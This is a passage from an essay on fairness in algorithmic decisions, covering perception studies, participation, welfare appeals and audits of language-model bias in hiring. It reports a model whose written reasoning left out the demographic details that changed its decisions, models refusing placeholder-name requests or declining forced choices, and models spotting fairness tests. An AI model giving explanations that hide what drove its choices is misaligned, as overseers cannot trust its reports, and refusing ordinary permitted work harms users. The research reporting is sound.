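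People's view of a gap can change with what they know about its cause. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most of them with some technical background, to rate systems that predict cancer. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was right 88 percent of the time, and one trained only on Race B was right 78 percent. Participants then rated three systems trained on both races: one that was 88 percent accurate for both, one that was 83 percent accurate for both, and one that kept the original 88 and 78 percent.

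Participants who knew nothing about the separate models, or knew that they did equally well, preferred systems with equal accuracy. When the separate models differed by ten points, the system that kept the difference got the highest average rating. This is odd, because the system with equal accuracy for both races would be better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants judged changes against the original figures. Participants may also have doubted that anyone could build the system with equal accuracy. Its ratings were not much lower, so this is weak evidence that people consider equal accuracy unfair. The preference for keeping the gap also became unclear when the race with the better results had more training data, presumably because participants then attributed the gap to the data.

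Other studies confirm that context matters, though sometimes only slightly. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), researchers gave participants different contexts and asked how fair they considered decisions about hiring and bail. Context affected ratings of all four kinds of fairness in one setting but only one kind in the other, and it never explained more than about 4 percent of the variation in answers. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), a study of sharing out goods, found that ratings depended on the information people had about the goods and their value.

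These experiments are a poor basis for choosing a criterion by poll. Participants judged different things, such as flags, loans and accuracy, and most had no personal stake. But the experiments support part of the case for deliberation, since people change their judgements when they learn something relevant. They also show a danger of deliberation, which is that whoever writes the briefing can influence the result.

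### Participation in practice

Some projects have involved people with a stake in the decisions. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues studied an algorithm for distributing donated food. *Negotiating AI fairness* (Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas, 2025) reports that the people involved disagreed about whether efficiency, equality or equity should decide who got the food, and about how to assess need. Lee and other colleagues later developed WeBuildAI, a framework that builds a model of each participant's preferences and combines the models in a kind of vote. People can then influence many later decisions without attending a meeting about each one.

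Wong would not consider this enough. In a related project, members of the public voted on which facts an algorithm could fairly use. Wong criticises the project because adding up preferences involves no exchange of reasons, so the majority never has to answer the people it outvotes or learn anything from them. This criticism is sound for a vote without discussion, but people can discuss a question before they vote on it. Designers also need some way to turn people's views into a rule that an algorithm can apply to thousands of decisions.

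Gibin and colleagues studied groups at risk of discrimination, including migrants, ethnic minorities, LGBTQ people and women at risk of social exclusion. They collected 171 complete survey responses, held six workshops of 4 to 20 people each, and interviewed 29 experts, mostly social scientists and computer scientists. The survey was not representative and was meant mainly to generate ideas for the workshops.

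The workshops began with a short lesson on AI. Some participants were surprised that banks already used it. They saw benefits in speed and cost but also wanted regulation and thorough testing for discrimination. One migrant found it unfair "that AI is judging" at all. Equalizing error rates would not address this objection, and a researcher who only asked participants to choose between criteria would not have heard it. One of the experts described other workshops, in which lenders wanted AI to be systematic and bank customers wanted it to take their personal circumstances into account. No fairness metric can fully satisfy both groups, because making exceptions for personal circumstances conflicts with applying a fixed rule.

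### Benefit recipients and the right of appeal

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to decide benefit claims. In two of their three studies, participants learned how much faster the AI was than public servants and how many more people it wrongly refused. They then gave their preference on a scale from 0, definitely a public servant, to 100, definitely the AI. Some answered for themselves, and others tried to predict the answers of the other group:

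| | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share receiving benefits | 20% | 48% |
| Extra wrongful refusals people accepted for each week saved | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| How much less recipients favoured AI than others did | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How much others overestimated recipients' support for AI | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| How much recipients underestimated others' support for AI | 4.8 points | 0.9 points |

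The differences are modest on a scale of 100, but they are in the same direction in both countries. In Britain, the researchers paid participants for accurate predictions. People who did not receive the benefit still overestimated recipients' support for AI, while recipients' small error could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that knowing a recipient, or having claimed other benefits, made non-recipients' predictions more accurate. In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems, and recipients gave speed about half as much weight as other people did.

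The British study also tested whether a right of appeal would make AI more acceptable. The researchers told some participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant, and these participants believed it. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), this slightly increased trust but did little to change people's basic view of using AI. The article by Dong and colleagues reports no statistically significant effect on preferences, so the right of appeal may not have changed preferences at all.

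This is evidence against offering appeals to win support for an unpopular system. It provides little evidence about how well appeals serve their main purpose, which is to correct mistakes. Nobody in the experiment had lost any money, and a right of appeal may matter more to someone who has just had a claim wrongly refused.

### Token participation and outvoted minorities

Critics call it participation washing when an organisation holds meetings, ignores what people say and then claims their approval. Gibin and colleagues describe a classification of participation that makes this easier to spot. In consultation, people help improve the experience of using a system. In inclusion, their values influence its design. In collaboration, they decide on its features. In ownership, they take part throughout and help decide what the system is for.

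Even a careful procedure can leave the people affected with no power to decide. In *AI-fairness*, Ciatto, Matteini and colleagues propose a questionnaire that guides an organisation towards a suitable definition of fairness. Experts in law, sociology, statistics and computer science write the questions, and managers responsible for the system answer them. The questions should identify the people affected, such as job applicants and welfare recipients, and the experts act as a link with them, but the managers make the decisions. This would help an organisation that had never thought about fairness, and it is more practical than gathering everyone for each choice, but it gives a welfare recipient no way to stop a system.

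The best protection against token participation is to decide in advance what effect participation will have. An organisation can promise to publish a reply to every objection, or give a group a veto over certain uses. Under Wong's fourth condition, a regulator would check that the organisation kept to the procedure. The drawback of a veto is that it leaves the existing process in place, and that process may be just as unfair.

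Giving everyone an equal vote creates another problem, because a government that followed public opinion would mostly follow people whose claims the system would never decide. In the American study, recipients were about a fifth of the participants, so the overall average was only about 1.2 points from the average answer of non-recipients but 4.7 points from that of recipients. Choosing well-meaning representatives from among non-recipients would not solve this, because they would probably overestimate how willing recipients were to accept AI.

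Majorities do not always support burdens on a minority. An Australian survey, *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services*, described a system that checked groups at high risk of welfare overpayment twice as often as before. Only 38.9 percent of respondents supported it, even though it saved money and reduced checks on other people. But people who depend on benefits should not have to rely on the majority's goodwill. An organisation can recruit more of them, report their answers separately and require a specific reply to their objections. Badano's condition supports this, because it gives most weight to the people with the strongest complaint, however few they are.

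### What explanations and appeals miss

Many explanations describe what would have changed the result, for example that an applicant would have got a loan if she had earned £2,000 more. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that such explanations, like publishing details of the system, promise to empower people but create problematic relationships of dependence. She prefers explanations that help the public scrutinise those in power. The loan applicant has learned how to satisfy the bank's rule, but she has no way to tell whether the rule is a good one. She still needs her own explanation to correct an error in her file, but to challenge the rule, she and everyone else need the bank to publish its reasons for it.

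An individual appeal is also a poor way to choose a fairness criterion. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller called a dispute polycentric if a change for one party affects many others. He thought courts were badly suited to such disputes because they hear only two sides. *Polycentrism, not polemics?* (2025) applies this idea to bias in AI. In the earlier example of groups A and B, lowering A's false positive rate to match B's while keeping the same predictive value meant missing most of the people in A who have the outcome. If the outcome is violent crime, future victims have an interest in that choice, but they would not be present when one member of A appealed. The article recommends assessing all the affected interests before anyone uses the system, with transparency and other forms of accountability as a secondary safeguard. It accepts that this can manage bias but not eliminate it.

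Appeals also reach only the people who make them. Suppose that 500 students with children and 500 without need the university's hardship grant, and that the system wrongly refuses 75 in each group. Both figures are exactly at the agreed limit of 15 percent. Students with children have less time, so only 15 of the 75 appeal, compared with 60 of the 75 without children. Every appeal succeeds:

| | With children | Without children |
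| --- | --- | --- |
| Students in need | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongly refused at first | 75 (15%) | 75 (15%) |
| Successful appeals | 15 | 60 |
| Still wrongly refused | 60 (12%) | 15 (3%) |

The appeals helped both groups, but they turned equal error rates into a fourfold gap. Both final rates are below 15 percent, so the university's promise to suspend the system would not apply. Someone who counted only successful appeals would also find four times as many mistakes about students without children and might wrongly conclude that the system was biased against them.

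To find the real pattern, the university would have to review a random sample of refusals, including those nobody had contested. Talking to students might have alerted it to the problem, since students with children could have said they had no time to appeal. But it would need the sample to learn how many of these parents the system had wrongly refused.

Before the reviewers could produce these figures, someone had to decide what counts as need and choose to check students with children as a group. The university would still have to decide how to respond to the figures. It could review every refusal automatically, help parents with their appeals or simplify the form for everyone. Each option would cost money that could otherwise go to grants, so students with and without children would both have reason to take part in the decision.

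## Instructing language models to be fair

The technical fixes described so far need a formula that specifies which numbers to equalise. With a large language model (LLM), which learns from huge amounts of text to respond to written instructions, people can instead write "Do not discriminate". But what the model treats as discrimination then depends on its training. In experiments, such instructions have often failed to remove gaps between groups. They have also led models to give wrong answers to questions where a difference between groups matters.

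### Why group statistics are hard to apply

To calculate a false positive rate, an auditor needs a population, a yes-or-no prediction about each person and a record of what happened. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve an email supplies none of these. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definitions of fairness either do not extend to general-purpose models or are infeasible to enforce.

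Much of the difficulty comes from the variety of uses a language model has. A court can check a risk score on defendants in its own area, but a model with users worldwide has no obvious population to check it on. The attributes it should ignore also change with the task. A lender may have to disregard an applicant's gender, while a doctor may need to know a patient's sex, and an email about a conflict at work may make no sense without the sex of the people involved. Removing all traces of protected attributes would leave the model with too little information to be useful. Individual and counterfactual fairness are no easier to apply, since each use would need its own similarity measure or causal diagram.

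Developers cannot easily keep group membership out of the training text either. In an example from Anthis and colleagues, Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" to hide her national origin also deletes the clue that she went to Brazil.

Combining systems that are each fair can also produce unfair results. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that two models each approve 50 of the men and 50 of the women. If both models approve the same 50 men but have no approved women in common, an employer that requires both approvals will interview 50 men and no women.

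Several of these obstacles are easier to handle when a model does one fixed task, such as screening a company's applicants. The population is then the people who applied, the output is yes or no, and the law lists the protected attributes. An auditor can compare selection rates, and error rates too if there is a record of who would have done the job well. But the model can still infer an applicant's group from the rest of the application, and if base rates differ, the definitions conflict as they do for any other predictor.

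### Testing models with matched résumés

Most experiments on hiring avoid the conflict between fairness definitions by giving a model the same résumé under different names and comparing the answers. The groups are then equally qualified by design, so there is no mathematical reason their results must differ.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models in this way on about 6,000 real American job advertisements. Each model acted as a hiring manager and decided whether to offer a phone interview. It judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed in the race their names suggested, and 13 of the models also judged 48,048 pairs who differed in gender. The table shows the gaps in interview rates for five models, in percentage points:

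| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The gaps of 0.14 points or less could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white and male candidates. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. One old model is weak evidence for a change between generations, though OpenAI's models went from favouring white candidates to favouring Black candidates and then to no measurable gap.

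Training may explain part of the reversal. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and human norms. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after the second stage. The second stage made the advantages of female and Black candidates about five times as large, and a penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large. Models that had gone through both stages still did not treat identical candidates alike. Across 20 such models, women were selected 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8 percent more often than otherwise identical white candidates. Disabled candidates were selected 6 percent less often than candidates without a disability.

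The direction of a gap can also depend on what the model is asked. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions and asked for salary estimates. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by about 1 to 3 percent. Part of this gap came from descriptions such as "technical" in the male versions and "understanding" in the female ones. But when the descriptions were identical and the model acted as an ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models. An employer that audited only its interview decisions would miss a gap like this.

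More recent models have done better in at least one test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, loans and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups found a reliable difference. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

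When candidates were identical except for their names, the models usually described the request as a fairness test, which might explain why they behaved well. But Vohra and Ravikiran also hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality. The models rarely described these requests as tests unless the researchers suggested that answer, and there was still no reliable gap between demographic groups. For loans and triage, the hidden comparisons were too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as one reported in an earlier study. Candidates did better when they were listed first, and this effect was about as large as any demographic difference.

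### Telling the model not to discriminate

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tried several instructions, including one stating that discrimination was illegal and another stressing that avoiding it was "really important", with up to four repetitions of "really". They also asked models to think aloud about avoiding bias. A separate version also asked them to avoid favouring historically disadvantaged groups. An instruction just to be fair does not specify whether a model may prefer the disadvantaged candidate when two candidates are equally qualified.

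Such instructions nearly eliminated the gaps in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this with four instructions, then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash offered interviews to Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than to otherwise identical white candidates, despite the instructions. The gap for a smaller model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. Asking the leading models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so realistic details might bring gaps back in newer models too.

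The models' stated reasons did not reveal the problem. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet made a different decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic details changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender in these cases.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, under male and female names. The models scored female candidates 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Instructing the models to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender" reduced the gap to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance.

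Deleting the names removed nearly all of the gap, but this was inevitable because the male and female versions of each résumé were then identical. Real résumés contain other clues, and Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates who mentioned a historically Black college, even on résumés without names. Deleting names also had a side effect in the Japanese experiment, where GPT-4o refused 42 percent of requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

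Karvonen and Marks had more success when they edited the models directly. They found the patterns in a model's internal calculations that distinguished Black from white candidates and men from women, then set those patterns to a neutral midpoint for everyone. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points even with realistic prompts. An employer that uses a model over the internet usually cannot make such an edit. Someone also has to choose which attributes to neutralise, and Karvonen and Marks did not test whether their edit helps disabled candidates.

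Fairness instructions have had mixed results in other kinds of writing. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026), they made recommendations fairer, but the models sometimes overcorrected, for example by suggesting news about women's empowerment. In *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), asking for diverse and unstereotyped descriptions of imaginary users did not significantly improve any measure of bias. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) reports cases where an instruction made a bias worse or reversed it.

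### Questions where the group matters

An instruction to ignore people's groups assumes that the group is irrelevant, and sometimes it is not. Under American law, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jews. A shop that bans headwear can refuse to let an employee wear a baseball cap, but it may have to allow a hijab. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested whether models recognise such cases. They built a set of 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for a distinction between two groups and half for equal treatment. They used two measures:

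- Difference awareness is the share of the questions calling for a distinction that the model answers correctly.
- Contextual awareness takes those correct answers and divides them by the same number plus the cases where the model drew a distinction but should have treated the groups alike.

Suppose 1,000 questions call for a distinction between groups and 1,000 do not. A model that answers 600 of the first set correctly and draws a needless distinction in 200 of the second has a difference awareness of 600/1,000, or 0.6, and a contextual awareness of 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that always treated groups alike would have a difference awareness of zero, yet it could get a perfect result on most older fairness tests, since 32 of the 37 that the researchers reviewed rewarded models for ignoring differences.

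GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular older tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led models to draw more distinctions where they should not have.

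Some of the "correct" answers are disputable. Half the questions concern facts, including law, and half concern values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Wang, Phan and colleagues expect the model to distinguish a Lakota from a white American. Someone who thinks anyone may wear one would reject that answer, so a low score on these questions may reflect moral disagreement rather than a mistake.

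Those results are for models from 2024. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 697 pairs of equally qualified people in settings such as hiring, housing and education. They asked each model which person was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, which one should. When the two people differed by race, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted unequal outcomes in 82 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 2 percent. GPT-5.5 may have been reasonably cautious, but its answers would not help someone who wanted to know where discrimination is likely. Bhargava and colleagues count equal treatment as the right answer to who should get the better outcome, but they acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action might favour the disadvantaged person.

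### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis. Google had tuned its image generator to show a range of people, which makes sense when someone asks for a picture of a doctor. But Gemini also varied race and gender in pictures of historical soldiers and politicians who had almost all been white men.

Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan announced in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had paused Gemini's image generation feature for images of people, three weeks after launching it. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes his explanation that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Michigan Public (2024) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that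 some of the responses had "shown bias".

Google could add an exception for historical pictures, but that rule, like others, would not fit every case. A theatre director planning a play about America's founders with a racially mixed cast might want a picture that a historian would reject.

### Correcting silently or asking

Gemini could have asked the director and the historian what they needed. A model can explain that people disagree, offer alternatives or ask a question instead of silently correcting its output. Wang, Phan and colleagues give the example of the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which does not specify the doctor's sex. A translation program can offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" and let the user choose.

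Silent correction is suitable when people broadly agree on the right result and the user has no real choice to make. If a model's salary estimate rises when "Mrs." becomes "Mr.", the developer should fix this without asking each employer for permission. Questions to the user are also a nuisance when the facts settle the matter. Someone who asks which sex the American military draft applies to should be told that it applies to men, without a discussion of whether that is fair.

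It is better for a model to discuss the options when the answer depends on a disputed value or a missing fact, and someone is there to reply. Suppose that a college administrator asks a model to award 100 scholarships fairly among applicants from rich and poor schools. If the model applies a single cutoff without telling her, it has made a moral choice for her. It could instead show her the different lists that a single cutoff and equal award rates would produce, and ask what the scholarships are for. Her answer would not replace a discussion with the students. She should also be wary of the model's explanations for ranking one student above another, because the reasons Claude 4 Sonnet gave for its hiring decisions left out what had changed those decisions.

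A model that has to answer yes or no cannot ask a question or explain competing definitions of fairness. Gao and colleagues told their models to answer with exactly one word and excluded replies that contained neither "yes" nor "no". An employer whose screening system requires one of those words has to choose a standard of fairness before using the system, and an applicant can object to a particular decision only afterwards.

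Forcing a model to choose can also hide the lack of any good reason for its choice. When Bhargava and colleagues told six models to select one of two equally qualified people, all six tended to choose whoever was listed first. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to choose in 15 percent of the hiring cases, despite the instruction. An employer could add a third answer, such as "refer to a recruiter", but would then have to pay recruiters to decide those cases and tell them what standard to use.
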